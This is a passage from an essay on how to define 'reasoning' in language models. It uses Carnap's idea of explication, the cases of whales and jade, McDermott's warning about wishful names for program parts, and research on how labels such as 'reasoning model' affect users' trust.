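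Whether reasoning is a natural kind is partly an empirical question. Warm blood, lungs and milk tend to occur together in animals because mammals inherited them from common ancestors. If reasoning is a natural kind, then using intermediate results, applying rules to new cases and dropping unsupported conclusions should also tend to occur together, and something should explain why. If one intervention damaged all three abilities in a model and left its other abilities alone, that would be evidence that they share a mechanism. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest lens directions, Claude could no longer answer two-step questions but did almost as well as before on multiple-choice ones. This is the kind of evidence needed, but it doesn't cover all three abilities.

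Researchers would then have to find the same grouping in people, which may be hard because different people seem to solve the same syllogisms in different ways. The word "reasoning" could turn out to be like "jade", which a French chemist found in 1863 to cover two different minerals. People went on calling both minerals jade, though they could just as well have kept the name for one.

In the whale example, the discovery that whales are mammals didn't fix the boundary of "fish". Mammals form a natural group that includes whales, but a salmon is more closely related to a whale than to a shark. Biologists who group animals strictly by ancestry therefore can't count both salmon and sharks as fish without counting whales too. Biologists who use the word for salmon and sharks but not for whales are choosing to leave whales out.

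### Better and worse definitions

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. He treated such a choice as neither a discovery nor merely a matter of taste. In his fullest account, *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he said the new concept should be reasonably similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (meaning that scientists can use it to state many general laws) and, where possible, simple.

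One of Carnap's examples was the word "fish". People had used it for almost any animal that lives in water, and zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one because they could make many more true generalizations about the animals it covered. On his account, people who had called whales fish weren't mistaken, but the zoologists had good reasons for the change.

One can judge proposed definitions of reasoning in the same way. "Never breaks a rule of logic" is exact and simple, but it excludes every human being, so it is too far from what people mean by reasoning. "Works out an intermediate result and uses it" is closer and easy to test, but it includes the pocket calculator, which some people will think rules it out. Carnap would also want to know what else one can predict about a system that fits the definition. If models that use intermediate results on familiar questions also did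 better on unfamiliar ones, the definition would be worth adopting. If the property predicted nothing else, there would be little point in calling it reasoning.

Measuring activations can help people choose a useful definition of "reasoning", because it can show which properties occur together inside a model and which of them predict its behaviour.

A definition of reasoning may suit one purpose but not another. Someone who monitors a model for dangerous plans needs to know whether its answer depends on the steps it writes down. A psychologist comparing models with people may care more whether both make the same mistakes. Chalmers expects to find several useful concepts near most philosophical words, just as biologists have more than one concept of a gene, and he suggests adding subscripts to tell them apart. Readers of a paper that claimed "reasoning₁" for a model would at least know to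 check the definition.

### Names and trust

The word researchers choose can mislead them. In 1976 Drew McDermott warned artificial intelligence researchers against "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what they hope part of a program does. Someone who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may soon believe that it understands. McDermott advised calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone still thought it understood. Højer and colleagues think the warning still applies to researchers who test language models for "understanding" and "reasoning".

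The names given to features can also mislead. If Galichin and colleagues had called their 46 reasoning features G0001 to G0046, readers would have learned just as much from the experiments and been less tempted to assume that the features had anything to do with reasoning. Dismissive names can mislead in the same way, since calling a model "autocomplete" doesn't show that it lacks intermediate results.

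Names also influence people outside the laboratory. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), researchers showed people different kinds of messages about language models, then asked which of 40 mental capacities the models have. Presenting the models as companions changed the answers. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a warning that people who ascribe cognitive abilities to AI might rely too much on its advice and emotional support. Together, these sources make it plausible that selling a product as a "reasoning model" raises people's trust in it, though neither tested that label directly.

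A manager who hears that language models don't really reason may wrongly conclude that they can't find a flaw in a company's software, and leave the software unprotected. Chalmers notes that people react to words like "torture" and "terrorism" themselves, so philosophers can't remove the consequences of using them by distinguishing two senses. "Reasoning" is a milder case, but a patient deciding whether to follow a model's medical advice may well take the word as a promise that the advice is reliable. The patient needs to know how often such advice is right, because a model can reason in every sense discussed here and still be wrong.
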